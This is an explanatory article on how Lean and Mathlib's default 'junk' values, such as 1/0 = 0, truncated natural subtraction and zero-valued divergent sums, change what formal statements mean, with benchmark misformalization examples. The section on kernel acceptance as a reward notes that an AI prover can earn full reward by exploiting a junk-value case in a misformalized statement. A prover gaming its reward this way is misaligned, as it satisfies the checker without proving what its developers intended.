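# Junk values in Lean and Mathlib: how division by zero, truncated subtraction and other default values change what a formal statement says

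## Why Lean gives a value to 1/0

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. People write mathematical statements and proofs in it as code, and it checks whether each proof is correct. A community of contributors maintains Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which supplies most of the definitions that formal statements rely on, such as those of real numbers, integrals and derivatives. In Lean with Mathlib, 1/0 equals 0. So does 2 − 3 if 2 and 3 are natural numbers, and so does the square root of the real number −1.

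Lean users call default values like the one for 1/0 junk values. They cause no contradiction, but they affect what a formal statement means. A theorem that looks like a familiar one may also cover cases that the familiar one does not, and those cases may make it false or easier to prove than its author intended. Lean checks proofs automatically, but it cannot check that a statement means what its author had in mind.

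### Statements, proofs and the kernel

A theorem in Lean has a fixed layout, which Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025), in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, explain for newcomers from physics. The keyword `theorem` and a name come first, then the variables and assumptions, then a colon and the claim. The proof comes last, usually after the word `by`. Here is a small example:

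```lean
theorem cancel (a b : ℝ) (h : b ≠ 0) : a / b * b = a := by
  simp [h]
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that, for real numbers a and b, if b is not zero, then (a/b)·b = a. The hypothesis that b is not zero is named h. A condition like h, which keeps an undefined input out of a statement, is called a guard. Anyone who uses `cancel` has to supply a proof that their b is not zero.

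The second line is the proof. It calls `simp`, one of Lean's tactics, which are programs that construct proofs for the user. A tactic can be long and complicated, and it can have bugs. Those bugs do not endanger the result, because whatever a tactic produces goes to Lean's kernel, a small program that only checks finished proofs.

The kernel checks whether the proof establishes exactly the formal statement, given the definitions in the file and the libraries it imports, but not whether the statement is the right one. Lean's reference manual treats the validity of a proof and the meaning of a theorem as separate questions. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines, notes that someone can very easily write a complicated-looking statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it without having stated the Riemann hypothesis anywhere. Mathlib's maintainers have checked the library's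 statements of several famous theorems and conjectures. For a result that Mathlib does not state, the guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm that the code corresponds to the mathematical claim.

### Total functions and junk values

Every function in Lean has a type, which specifies what kind of input it takes and what kind of output it returns. Division on the reals takes two real numbers and returns a real number, so it must return one for every pair, including pairs whose second member is 0. A function that returns a value for every input of its type is called total. Division as taught in school is partial because it leaves cases such as 1/0 undefined, so whoever defines division in Lean must choose values, called junk values, for those cases.

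Mathlib sets the inverse of 0 to 0, a convention recorded in its *Division (semi)rings and (semi)fields*. Since a/b means a times the inverse of b, a/0 = a·0 = 0 for every a.

Subtraction on the natural numbers has a different gap, because there are no negative numbers to return. Lean uses truncated subtraction, which gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative. Lean's *Natural Numbers* gives the example 8 − 20 = 0. Likewise, 2 − 3 = 0, so (2 − 3) + 3 is 3, not 2. The result depends on the type of the numbers, and on the integers 2 − 3 is −1 as usual. A beginner can easily end up with the wrong type because Lean treats a bare 2 as a natural number unless something in the expression indicates otherwise, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard points out in his Imperial College London course notes, *An introduction to the real numbers*.

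The third example is the square root. Mathlib has one version that accepts only nonnegative reals and another, `Real.sqrt`, that accepts any real. `Real.sqrt` replaces a negative input by 0 and then takes the root, so √(−1) = 0. The familiar law (√x)² = x therefore needs the hypothesis 0 ≤ x. Mathlib also has the theorem that, for every real x, (√x)² is the larger of x and 0.

Logarithms, derivatives, infinite sums and integrals have junk values too.

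### Why no contradiction follows

People who meet these conventions for the first time tend to have the same worry. Boldt (2025), in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, put it to Zulip, the chat server of the Lean community: many joke proofs that 1 = 0 depend on a hidden division by zero, so might Lean accept one somewhere deep inside a complicated argument? Bhavik Mehta replied that the usual proofs of 1 = 0 fail in Lean because, at some step, a theorem about division does not apply. The shortest such proof shows where:

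1. 1/0 = 0, by the convention.
2. Multiply both sides by 0. Then (1/0)·0 = 0·0 = 0.
3. But (1/0)·0 = 1, because (a/b)·b = a.
4. Hence 1 = 0.

Steps 1 and 2 are correct in Lean. Step 3 applies the theorem `cancel` from above with a = 1 and b = 0, but `cancel` requires a proof that b ≠ 0. Here that would be a proof that 0 ≠ 0, which does not exist, so the derivation fails at step 3.

In *Square root of -1 as a Real*, Dan Abramov (2025) asked whether anything in Lean forces the library's theorems about square roots to include their nonnegativity conditions, or whether everyone relies on careful maintainers. Aaron Liu answered that the definition itself forces them. `Real.sqrt` returns the true root if 0 ≤ x and 0 otherwise, so a proof about it has to deal with both cases, and sometimes the only way to rule out the second is to assume 0 ≤ x. For example, the law √(ab) = √a·√b is false without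 a condition, because at a = b = −1 the left side is √1 = 1 and the right side is 0·0 = 0. The kernel would therefore reject any attempted proof of the unconditional law, however careless the person who wrote it. `cancel` needs its condition for the same reason, since without it the case a = 1, b = 0 would give 0 = 1.

Explaining why one fallacy fails does not rule out a cleverer derivation of a contradiction. In the post *1/0 = 0*, the programmer Hillel Wayne (2018) works through several attempted contradictions, but admits in a footnote that refuting the common ones does not prove consistency, and leaves out the full proof as too technical. The idea behind the proof is simple, and it appears in Buzzard's notes. Define a function f on the reals by f(x) = √x for x ≥ 0 and f(x) = 37 for x < 0. Nobody would expect this definition to make mathematics inconsistent, because f is an ordinary function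 with an odd choice of values.

Lean's division is a function of the same sort. Write D(a, b) for the function that returns a times the inverse of b when b is not zero, and returns 0 when it is. D is a valid function in ordinary mathematics. Lean's symbol `/` is a name for D, so "1/0 = 0" means that D(1, 0) = 0, not that 0 has an inverse. If someone derived a contradiction from facts about D, replacing D with its definition throughout would give a contradiction in the theory of the real numbers that does not involve division by zero. The convention therefore cannot introduce a new contradiction. It also adds no axiom. Because 1/0 = 0 follows from a definition, it never appears when Lean lists the axioms on which a theorem depends.

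The choice of junk value affects which step of a fallacious argument fails. Wayne considers a version of the argument that first rearranges (1/0)·0 into 1·(0/0) and then replaces 0/0 by 1. Under a convention with x/0 = 1, the rearrangement fails, since (1/0)·0 is 0 while 1·(0/0) is 1. Under Lean's convention, the rearrangement is valid because both expressions are 0, but the replacement fails because 0/0 is 0 and the law a/a = 1 still needs a ≠ 0. No value for 1/0 would make every law of division hold, because (1/0)·0 would have to be 1, and in a field anything times 0 is 0.

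Wayne also answers an objection from calculus, that the limit of sin(x)/x as x goes to 0 is 1, while in Lean the value at 0 is sin(0)/0 = 0. These don't conflict, because a limit need not equal the value at the point. The function is discontinuous at 0. In another Zulip thread, *Opaque junk values for partial functions*, Johan Commelin replied to Voss (2023) that he thought there were plenty of good algebraic reasons for x/0 = 0, but he called it garbage from the point of view of topology.

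### What the convention saves

Consistency makes the convention permissible, but the reason for adopting it is convenience. The convention is older than Lean. Wayne quotes Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, as saying that an early definition of division in that system happened to give n/0 = 0, and that a number of people then noticed x/0 = 0 was useful. Mathlib's contributors give a similar reason in their documentation, which is that a total function lets people write the inverse of x without having to keep checking that x ≠ 0. For a longer explanation, they refer puzzled beginners to Buzzard's 2020 blog post, *Division by zero in type theory: a FAQ*.

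The work required by the stricter way is easy to underestimate. When Boldt asked whether the advantages outweigh the risk of misreading, Jireh Loreaux suggested writing the fraction 1/((2/3) + (4/5)) using a form of division, also available in Mathlib, that accepts only denominators known to be invertible. The writer then has to prove that 3, 5 and 2/3 + 4/5 are nonzero before the expression exists. As Commelin remarked in the discussion that Abramov started, ordinary notation also has no place for these proofs.

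In the same discussion, Mario Carneiro described a more technical nuisance. Suppose the square root took two arguments, a number and a proof that the number is nonnegative. Lean's basic rewriting command could not then replace x + y with y + x under the root, because the attached proof is about x + y and the command cannot change the number and the proof together. Eric Wieser objected that a different command probably handles this case. Carneiro accepted that there are ways around the problem but said it was a practical one, among many inconveniences for Lean users when functions take proofs as arguments.

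There is a further saving in the theorems themselves. Some laws lose their guards altogether, and Buzzard's standard example is

(a + b)/c = a/c + b/c.

In a textbook, the identity (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c requires c ≠ 0. Mathlib's version, `add_div`, has no condition on c. The usual proof works when c is nonzero, and when c is zero the identity becomes 0 = 0 + 0. Users can therefore split a fraction without first proving that the denominator is nonzero. This theorem is also a reason to choose 0 over other default values. If x/0 had the same value k for every x, the case c = 0 would be k = k + k, which is true only when k = 0.

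Some laws still require a nonzero denominator. One is (b + a)/b = 1 + a/b, which is next to `add_div` in the same file. At b = 0, its left side is 0 and its right side is 1. Neither law looks more likely to fail than the other, and only substituting zero for the denominator shows which one does.

Integrals supply a weightier example. Mathlib gives the integral of a function the value 0 if the function is not integrable, that is, if the integral does not exist in the ordinary sense. Now take the change-of-variables formula, which in one dimension is the substitution rule of school calculus:

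∫ over f(s) of g(y) dy = ∫ over s of |det f′(x)| · g(f(x)) dx.

Here s is a measurable set, f is differentiable on s and never takes the same value twice there, and det f′(x) measures how much f stretches space near x. A textbook would also require g to be integrable, but Mathlib's version assumes nothing about g. In the thread that Voss began, Sébastien Gouëzel, who has written much of Mathlib's analysis, cited the formula as a good example of what junk values are for, because if g is not integrable, both sides are 0 and the equation is still true.

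For example, let s be the open interval from 0 to 1, and let f(x) = x² and g(y) = 1/y. The left side is the integral of 1/y from 0 to 1, which diverges, so Lean assigns it 0. On the right, the stretching factor is 2x and g(f(x)) is 1/x², so the integrand is 2/x. That integral also diverges and gets 0, so the formula becomes 0 = 0.

Boldt had found this theorem in a Lean textbook and could not translate it back into mathematics. One of the integrals might be 0 because it does not exist, while the other exists and equals 0. The equation would then be true but uninformative. Gouëzel agreed that the formula alone does not rule this out, but replied that a sanely written library should have a companion theorem nearby. Mathlib has one immediately before the formula. It states that g is integrable on f(s) exactly when |det f′(x)| · g(f(x)) is integrable on s. Together, the two theorems leave only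 two cases: either both integrals exist and the formula is the classical one, or neither exists and the formula reads 0 = 0.

### Kernel acceptance as a reward

Misreadings of this kind matter more when the proofs are written by an AI system that is rewarded for each one Lean accepts. Developers often train such systems, called provers, by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the system's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In the basic set-up, the developers start with a large collection of formal statements. The prover writes candidate proofs for a statement, Lean runs each of them, and a candidate gets a reward of 1 if the kernel accepts it and 0 if not. No human has to grade the proofs, and a wrong proof gets no reward as long as the kernel is sound. But the reward does not depend on whether the formal statement says what its author intended.

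A beginners' exercise in Lean, `∃ x : ℚ, 1 / x = 0`, appears to ask whether some rational number has a reciprocal equal to zero. CoCalc's *Hints for challenge 7* warns that any mathematician would answer no, but the statement is true in Lean because x = 0 works. The exercise is there to teach students about junk values. If the same line appeared in a training set as an attempt to state a real theorem about reciprocals, it would be a misformalization, which is a formal statement that does not mean what its author intended. A prover that answered x = 0 would still receive the full reward, and the kernel would be right to accept the proof, because it correctly proves the formal statement.

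Stricter proof checking does not help with this. Lean's developers class unreviewed AI-generated proofs with those that may be malicious, and for these they recommend comparator, a tool that checks that the submitted theorem exactly matches the statement in a trusted file, including every definition involved. In its strictest mode, it also runs the proof through several independently written kernels. Even then, one of the remaining assumptions listed in the manual is that the trusted statement contains no human error. If that statement contains an unguarded 1/x, all of those kernels will accept a proof that exploits the case x = 0.

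## Looking up what an undefined operation returns

To understand what a formal statement means at a degenerate input, a reader has to know which value Lean returns there, and no general rule gives that value. In *1-2=0?*, Zhai (2024) asked the Lean community whether junk values were specified anywhere. Kyle Miller replied that the choices are made case by case, and that the documentation of each definition usually, "or at least hopefully", explains the value and the reason for it.

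Zero is the most common choice but not the only one. These are the conventions that most often matter:

| Operation | Exceptional case | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a / b`, `b⁻¹` in a field (ℚ, ℝ, ℂ) | b = 0 | 0 | 5 / 0 = 0 |
| `a / b` on ℕ | b = 0 | 0 | 5 / 0 = 0 |
| | inexact division | rounds down | 21 / 5 = 4 |
| `a / b` on ℤ | b = 0 | 0 | −5 / 0 = 0 |
| | inexact division | rounds so that the remainder is positive | −7 / 2 = −4 |
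| `a % b` on ℕ and ℤ | b = 0 | a | 5 % 0 = 5 |
| `a - b` on ℕ | a < b | 0 | 8 − 20 = 0 |
| `Int.toNat x` | x < 0 | 0 | −5 becomes 0 |
| `Real.sqrt x` | x < 0 | 0 | √(−4) = 0 |
| `Real.log x` | x = 0 | 0 | log 0 = 0 |
| | x < 0 | log(−x) | log(−2) = log 2 |
| `Real.arcsin x` | x > 1 | π/2 | arcsin 2 = π/2 |
| | x < −1 | −π/2 | arcsin(−2) = −π/2 |
| `deriv f x` | f not differentiable at x | 0 | the absolute value function at 0 |
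| `∫ x, f x` | f not integrable | 0 | 1/x from 0 to 1 |
| `∑' i, f i` | no unconditional sum | 0 | 1 + 2 + 3 + … = 0 |
| `∏' i, f i` | no unconditional product | 1 | 1 · 2 · 3 · … = 1 |
| `sSup s` on ℝ | s empty or unbounded above | 0 | the supremum of ℝ |
| `sInf s` on ℝ | s empty or unbounded below | 0 | the infimum of ℝ |
| `sSup s` on ℕ | s unbounded | 0 | the supremum of the primes |
| `sInf s` on ℕ | s empty | 0 | the infimum of ∅ |
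| `Set.ncard s` (number of elements) | s infinite | 0 | the set of primes |
| `Module.finrank K V` (dimension) | V infinite-dimensional | 0 | real polynomials over ℝ |
| `a[i]!` (element i of a list or array) | i past the end | default of the element type | 0 for a list of naturals |

### Division, remainders and subtraction

The value of 5 % 0 looks out of place, since the remainder is 5 and not 0. It follows from an identity. According to Lean's *Quotient and remainder*, the three main conventions for integer division all satisfy

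x % y + (x / y) · y = x

with no condition on y. When y = 0 the product vanishes whatever the quotient is, so x % 0 has to be x.

On the integers, rounding matters for nonzero divisors too. The exact quotient of −7 by 2 is −3.5, and Lean's `/` returns −4. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Integers*, `/` uses Euclidean division, in which the remainder must be at least 0 and less than the absolute value of the divisor. Since −7 = (−4)·2 + 1, the quotient is −4 and the remainder is 1. Lean therefore rounds down when the divisor is positive and up when it is negative, so 7 / (−2) = −3 and −7 / (−2) = 4. C rounds toward zero instead, as does Lean's `Int.tdiv`, which returns −3 for −7 and 2. `/` and `Int.tdiv` differ only when the dividend is negative and the division is inexact.

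Moving a calculation from ℕ to ℤ avoids truncated subtraction, but converting the result back to a natural number with `Int.toNat` can reintroduce it, because `Int.toNat` turns every negative number into 0. Another conversion function returns "none" for negative numbers.

Mathlib also has a subtraction on ℕ that returns an optional value, which is "none" when the true result is negative. Mathlib uses the same optional values to build the extended natural numbers, which are ℕ with an added infinity, and there "none" represents infinity. Lean therefore accepts a proof that 2 − 3, under this subtraction, is infinity. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean*, a collection of machine-checked curiosities, includes this result and the value of the Riemann zeta function at 1.

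### Numerals without a type

A bare 1/2 is 0, because Lean treats a numeral as a natural number when the context gives it no other type, and division on ℕ rounds down.

It is not always obvious which type Lean will give a numeral. In `x + 1/2`, where x is real, Lean reads both numerals as reals because of the addition, and the fraction is one half. In `x ^ (1/2)`, the exponent need not have the same type as the base, and Lean reads `1/2` as division of natural numbers, which gives 0. The whole expression is then x⁰ = 1, not √x. Writing the exponent as `(1/2 : ℝ)` gives √x.

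Lean's display does not help much here, because numbers of different types can look the same. In *Documenting lean pitfalls*, a discussion started by Voss (2025), Sabbir Rahman described a proof whose hypothesis and goal were both displayed as y ^ 3 = 10. Lean did not accept the hypothesis as a proof of the goal, because the 3 was a natural number in the hypothesis and a real number in the goal.

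Errors of this sort get into benchmarks. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of five Lean benchmarks, reproduce a problem that asks for the smallest integer n such that 1/2 < n/9. The answer is 5, because n has to exceed 4.5. The formal version is

```lean
theorem omni_theorem_2926 : IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5 := by sorry
```

where `sorry` stands for the missing proof. No part of this line mentions the reals or the rationals, so everything in it is a natural number. The left side of the inequality is 0, and the right side is n/9 rounded down, which first exceeds 0 at n = 9. The least element of the set is 9, and the theorem is false.

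### Square roots, arcsines and logarithms

Like `Real.sqrt`, the arcsine replaces an input outside its usual domain with the nearest number inside it. `Real.sqrt` treats a negative input as 0. The arcsine's usual domain is the interval from −1 to 1, so Mathlib's *Inverse trigonometric functions* gives −π/2, the value at −1, for every input below −1, and π/2, the value at 1, for every input above 1. The extended arcsine is continuous and never decreases.

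That method does not work for the logarithm, because log x falls without limit as x approaches 0 from above. Mathlib's *Real logarithm* instead sets log 0 = 0 and log(−x) = log x. It gives two reasons for this "unconventional extension": the law log(xy) = log x + log y holds for all nonzero x and y, not only positive ones, and the derivative of log is 1/x everywhere except at 0. The law can still fail when x or y is 0. For example, with x = 0 and y = 2, the left side is 0 and the right side is log 2.

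Some facts about this logarithm would look like errors in a textbook. If x is negative, exp(log x) is −x. The solutions of log x = 0 are 1, −1 and 0. The equation log(x/x) = 0 holds for every real x, including 0, because 0/0 = 0 and log 0 = 0.

### Sums that depend on the order of the terms

The alternating harmonic series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to log 2, about 0.693, but in Mathlib `∑' n : ℕ, (-1 : ℝ)^n / (n + 1)` equals 0.

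The cause is the default meaning of "sum" in Mathlib's *Infinite sum and product in a topological monoid*. A series has the sum a if, for every neighbourhood U of a, there is a finite set s of indices such that the terms indexed by any finite set containing s add up to a number in U. This definition does not depend on the order of the terms. Mathematicians call this unconditional convergence, and for real series it is the same as absolute convergence, meaning the series still converges when every term is replaced by its absolute value.

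The alternating harmonic series has no sum under this definition. Its positive terms 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on have an infinite total, so adding the indices of enough of them to any finite set s gives a larger finite set whose sum exceeds any given bound. No number a can satisfy the definition, so Mathlib returns 0.

Newer versions of Mathlib let users avoid this by choosing a summation filter, which specifies which finite sets of indices count and how they grow. Mathlib's *Summation filters* includes a conditional filter, which for series indexed by ℕ uses the first n terms and lets n go to infinity, as in a calculus course. Writing `∑'[L]` instead of `∑'` selects a filter L, and with the conditional filter the alternating harmonic series sums to log 2. The default has not changed, so `∑'` without a filter still means the unconditional sum, and the value is still 0. The relational predicate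 `HasSum`, which states that a series has a particular sum, and `Summable`, which states that it has some sum, use the same default, under which the alternating harmonic series is provably not summable.

Integrals have the same gap. The integral of sin(x)/x from 0 to infinity is π/2 if one integrates up to a bound and lets the bound grow. In Mathlib the value is 0, because its integral requires the absolute value of the function to have a finite integral, and |sin(x)/x| does not.

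For infinite products the default is 1, but some products that some textbooks would call divergent do have a value in Mathlib. The product of infinitely many factors 1/2 exists and equals 0. The product of all natural numbers, starting from 0, also exists and equals 0, since one factor is 0 and every large enough finite set contains it. Without that factor, the product 1 · 2 · 3 · … grows without limit, so Mathlib returns the default, 1.

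### Suprema, sizes and dimensions

The supremum of a set is its least upper bound. On the reals, Mathlib returns 0 for the supremum of a set that is empty or unbounded above, and both zeros are junk. For the empty set of natural numbers, Mathlib's *Indexed sup / inf in conditionally complete lattices* gives the supremum as the smallest element of the order, which is 0. This is correct, because every natural number is an upper bound of the empty set and 0 is the least of them. Mathlib also returns 0 for the infimum of this set, but that 0 is junk, because every natural number is a lower bound and there is no greatest one. If an author writes "the least n with property P" as an infimum on ℕ, a value of 0 can mean that 0 has the property or that no number has it.

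These zeros can appear even when the set in question is nonempty and bounded. In the thread that Voss started, Joseph Myers warned about suprema and infima with a condition on the index, and Floris van Doorn supplied an example that Lean accepts:

```lean
⨆ (x : ℝ) (_ : x < -3), x = 0
```

The expression `⨆ x < (-3 : ℝ), x` appears to be the supremum of all reals below −3, which is −3. Lean parses it as an outer supremum over all real x and an inner one over proofs that x < −3. For x = 5 there are no such proofs, so the inner supremum is over an empty collection and equals 0. The outer supremum is therefore over the numbers below −3 together with 0, so it equals 0. The supremum of the set, `sSup {x : ℝ | x < -3}`, is −3.

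`Set.ncard` and `Module.finrank` each convert a possibly infinite size to a natural number, and the conversion sends every infinite size to 0. An infinite set therefore has the same `ncard` as the empty set, and the space of all real polynomials has the same `finrank` as the space that contains only the zero vector. `Set.encard` skips the conversion and returns infinity for an infinite set.

### Reading past the end of a list

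Lean has several notations for the element at position i. `a[i]` requires a proof that i is in range. `a[i]?` returns an optional value, which is `none` if i is out of range. `a[i]!` needs no proof and always returns an element. If i is out of range, that element is the default value of the element type, which is 0 for natural numbers, as recorded in Mathlib. A running program also reports an error in this case, but in a theorem `a[i]!` is equal to the default.

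The cautious notations protect only against positions that are out of range when Lean looks them up. Zhai gave the example of reading a one-element list at position 1 − 2 with `a[i]?`. Truncated subtraction makes the position 0, so Lean returns the first element with no warning. Positions of type `Fin n`, the type of natural numbers below n, carry a similar risk because their arithmetic wraps around, so that 2 + 2 is 1 in `Fin 3`. Such a position is always in range, but it may point to an element the author did not intend.

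### Mistakes in published lists

People and language models often use a list of junk values when they write or check formal statements. Two such lists from AI research contain errors.

One list comes from ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025), which prints the instructions for a language model that judges proposed lemmas during the prover's training. The instructions include a short document on junk values, whose rules the judge must apply rigorously. The other list is an appendix to the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, and it describes the hazards that their static checkers look for. Both lists are right about division by zero, truncated subtraction and square roots, and the audit's appendix also correctly gives n % 0 = n.

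Both give log x = 0 for all x ≤ 0. In Mathlib, this is true only at 0 and −1, because the definition uses the absolute value of x for every x other than 0. An older copy of Mathlib's logarithm page has the same definition, so a recent change in the library does not explain the mistake.

The audit's appendix has two further errors. It gives arcsin x = 0 outside the interval from −1 to 1, where Mathlib has π/2 or −π/2. It also describes integer division as rounding toward zero. That entry may come from early versions of Lean, in which `/` did round toward zero. The developers later switched to the Euclidean rule, partly to agree with Mathlib.

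One error, about the sizes of infinite sets, appears only in ByteDance's document. Its entry for "Nat.encard" describes a function that returns a natural number, and 0 for infinite sets. That description fits `Set.ncard`. The name seems to combine `Nat.card`, which counts the elements of a type, with `Set.encard`, which returns infinity for infinite sets.

A judge that follows these entries can reject true statements and accept false ones. Mathlib proves that log(xy) = log x + log y for nonzero x and y, but a judge applying the document's rule would reject this lemma because, at x = y = −2, the rule makes the left side log 4 and the right side 0 + 0. The same judge would accept the claim that log x ≤ 0 for every x ≤ 1, which is false in Lean because log(−3) = log 3, or about 1.1. Mathlib's version of that lemma also requires x ≥ 0. The entry on "Nat.encard" could cause a similar error. One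 correct way to state that there are infinitely many primes is that the set of primes has `encard` equal to infinity, and a judge that applied the entry to `Set.encard` would call that false.

Errors in the appendix's list of values affect the audit's checkers less. When one of them finds a logarithm, it tries to prove that the input lies in the proper domain, and it reports the expression if the proof fails. This test doesn't use the junk value. Another checker searches for counterexamples by having Lean evaluate the statement, so it uses the values Lean actually returns rather than those in the appendix. But a wrong entry could mislead a person or a language model who later looks up the value in the list to decide whether a reported expression does any harm.

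Lean itself can settle most doubts in a line or two:

```lean
#eval (-7 : ℤ) / 2     -- prints -4
#eval (5 : ℕ) % 0      -- prints 5
example : Real.log (-2) = Real.log 2 := Real.log_neg_eq_log 2
example : Real.log (-1) = 0 := by simp
```

The command `#eval` computes values on ℕ, ℤ and ℚ. It is of little use for real functions such as the logarithm, whose values have to be established by proving an equation, usually with a library lemma. The choice of test input also matters. The rule "log x = 0 for x ≤ 0" holds at −1 but fails at −2, because Mathlib defines log x as log |x| for negative x, and log 1 is 0 while log 2 is not.

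Mathlib's documentation can give the wrong default value, but the definition determines what an operation returns. For example, the comment beneath a theorem about sums over a trivial summation filter gives the default for infinitely many nonzero terms as 1. The correct value is 0. The same comment appears under the matching theorem for products, where 1 is correct, so the wording probably came from there.

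Alex Meiburg argued in Voss's thread that somebody should maintain an index of junk values, and Edward van de Meent suggested keeping it as test files inside Mathlib. Meiburg then submitted such a file to the library. Unlike the entries of a list in a paper, each entry in the file is a small theorem, so Lean rejects the file if an entry is wrong or becomes wrong when the library changes. Julian Berman had proposed leaving the specific values out of Voss's guide to pitfalls, or at least warning readers not to rely on them. Voss replied that Mathlib's own lemmas seem to rely on them freely, as the one about log(x/x) does.

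## Predicting whether a junk value makes a statement easier, false or silent

A junk value can change what a theorem means only if the statement uses the operation that returns it. Junk values that occur only in the proof are harmless, because the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. Meiburg and colleagues give Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. Its statement needs only addition, powers with natural-number exponents and ≠, none of which has an undefined case. Any proof will involve division and much else, but this doesn't change what the theorem means.

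The operation can also be hidden inside a definition. Meiburg and colleagues' theorem concerns how fast an experimenter's error shrinks when distinguishing one quantum state from a set of alternatives. It uses the minimum, over a set of states σ, of the relative entropy D(ρ‖σ), which measures how distinguishable ρ is from σ and is infinite for some pairs. If D followed Mathlib's usual style, it would return 0 for those pairs. A single such σ would then make the minimum 0, and the theorem would be about a different quantity. Meiburg and colleagues let D be infinite instead, although this made the proof harder.

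### The effect of position

You can predict the effect of a junk value by picking an input where the operation is undefined, substituting the value Lean returns, and checking whether the formula is true or false there. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) gives a similar rule for checking formal translations, which is to substitute the value and see whether the formal statement makes a claim there that the original problem does not.

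The effect of a junk value depends on where the formula containing it appears in the statement. When a real number x is 0, the formula 1/x = 0 is true in Lean and x · (1/x) = 1 is false.

| Position of the formula | True at the bad input, like 1/x = 0 | False at the bad input, like x · (1/x) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion, under "for all x" | One more case, which holds | The theorem is refutable |
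| Conclusion, under "there exists x" | One more witness, so the theorem may be easy | No effect |
| Hypothesis about x | The theorem must also hold at the bad input, so it may be harder or refutable | The theorem does not apply to the bad input |

A statement is refutable if Lean can prove its negation although the intended theorem is true. "For all x, x · (1/x) = 1" is refutable if the author meant it only for nonzero x, because Lean defines 1/0 as 0 and the equation fails at x = 0. The beginners' exercise about a rational number whose reciprocal is 0 is a "there exists" statement, and the same definition makes x = 0 an extra witness.

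Hypotheses are easier to get wrong. On paper, "if 1/x = 0, then x = 5" is true because no x satisfies the hypothesis. In Lean, x = 0 satisfies it, so the statement is false. The hypothesis x · (1/x) = 1 instead excludes x = 0, which is harmless because the author did not mean to include 0. An exclusion does weaken the theorem when Lean's operation returns a junk value for an input that the intended theorem covers, as can happen with an infinite-dimensional space.

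When a hypothesis begins with "for all", a single case that cannot hold makes the whole hypothesis impossible to satisfy. One example is a problem from FormalMATH, a benchmark of 5,560 problems stated in Lean. The original problem is to prove that n divides a_n for any sequence a₁, a₂, … such that, for every positive n, the sum of a_d over the divisors d of n is 2ⁿ. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out in their audit that the formal version also lets n be 0. On paper every positive integer divides 0, but Mathlib's set of divisors has to be finite, and for 0 it is empty. The sum over an empty set is 0, while 2⁰ is 1, so the hypothesis includes the claim 0 = 1 and no sequence satisfies it. The theorem is vacuous, meaning that its hypotheses cannot all hold, so anything follows from them.

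The effect of a junk value on an inequality depends on the inequality's direction. Most junk values are 0, which satisfies every nonnegative upper bound and fails every positive lower bound. As a conclusion, "the sum is at most 1" is therefore true for a divergent series, and "the sum is at least 1" is false. As a hypothesis, the upper bound includes divergent series and the lower bound excludes them.

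Truncated subtraction usually causes less trouble in a plain comparison than in a statement that adds something to the difference or divides by it. For natural numbers, a − b ≤ c holds in Lean exactly when a ≤ b + c, as on paper, because when a < b, Lean's 0 and the negative number on paper are both at most c. But 0 ≤ a − b, which on paper means b ≤ a, holds for all a and b in Lean, and a − b = 0 no longer implies a = b.

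### Statements that become easy

On paper, the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows past every bound. Lean nevertheless accepts a proof that its sum is at most 1:

```lean
theorem harmonic_le_one : ∑' n : ℕ, (1 : ℝ) / (n + 1) ≤ 1 := by sorry
```

The missing proof shows that the series diverges, so the sum is 0 by convention, and then uses 0 ≤ 1. The divergence makes the claim false on paper but provable in Lean. The claim that the sum is at least 1 can be disproved in Lean, even though the first term alone is 1.

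An undefined term in a sum can be harmless. The sum of 1/(k(k + 1)) over k = 1, 2, 3, … is 1. If an author starts at k = 0 by mistake, the extra term is 1/0 = 0, and the sum is still 1.

As with sums, the junk value of a minimum can make an upper bound easier to prove. A natural way to write "the least n with property P is at most 10" is `sInf {n : ℕ | P n} ≤ 10`. Suppose P n is n² = 2. No natural number has this property, so the set is empty, its infimum is 0 by convention, and the inequality holds. In general, one can prove such a bound either by finding an n up to 10 with the property or by proving that no n has it. If the author wanted to know whether a small solution exists, the second kind of proof shows that there is no solution at all.

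The default value of `deriv` can supply an extra witness for an existence claim. One such claim is that some non-constant function f from the reals to the reals has `deriv f x = 0` at every x. The mean value theorem rules this out for differentiable functions, but the claim doesn't require f to be differentiable. One witness is the function f that is 1 at every rational number and 0 at every irrational number. Every interval contains both kinds of number, so f is discontinuous everywhere and has no derivative anywhere. Mathlib therefore gives `deriv f x` the default value 0 at every x, which makes the claim true.

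A single point where the function is not differentiable is enough to cause this problem. The step function that is 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise has derivative 0 away from the step, and Mathlib sets the derivative to 0 at the step. According to *Higher order differential calculus in mathlib* (2025), the library uses 0 here partly because many lemmas then stay true for functions that are not differentiable. However, the theorem that a function with derivative 0 everywhere is constant does not. Both functions above are counterexamples, and Mathlib's version also assumes that f is differentiable.

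In programs, the same thing happens with positions in a list or array. An author might write "the array a contains a 0" as

```lean
∃ i : ℕ, a[i]! = 0
```

The statement that some `a[i]!` is 0 is true for every finite array of natural numbers, including the empty one. For the array 3, 5, 7, the witness is i = 3, which is past the end, so Lean returns the default value, 0. For the same reason, the statement that every `a[i]!` is positive is false for every such array.

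### Statements that become false or harder

FormalMATH problem 5164 is about two sets of natural numbers. M contains every a² + 1 and N contains every b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. The intended theorem is that M is a proper subset of N. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M, and also 1, which is not in M. The formal statement does the arithmetic in the natural numbers:

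| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 on paper | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in Lean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

In Lean, N is {5, 10, 17, …}. It lacks 2, which M contains, so M is not a subset of N. Instead, N is a proper subset of M. Lean subtracts before it adds, and b² − 4b is negative for b = 1, 2 and 3, so Lean truncates it to 0. An author who checks only that the final value of b² − 4b + 5 is never negative will miss the problem.

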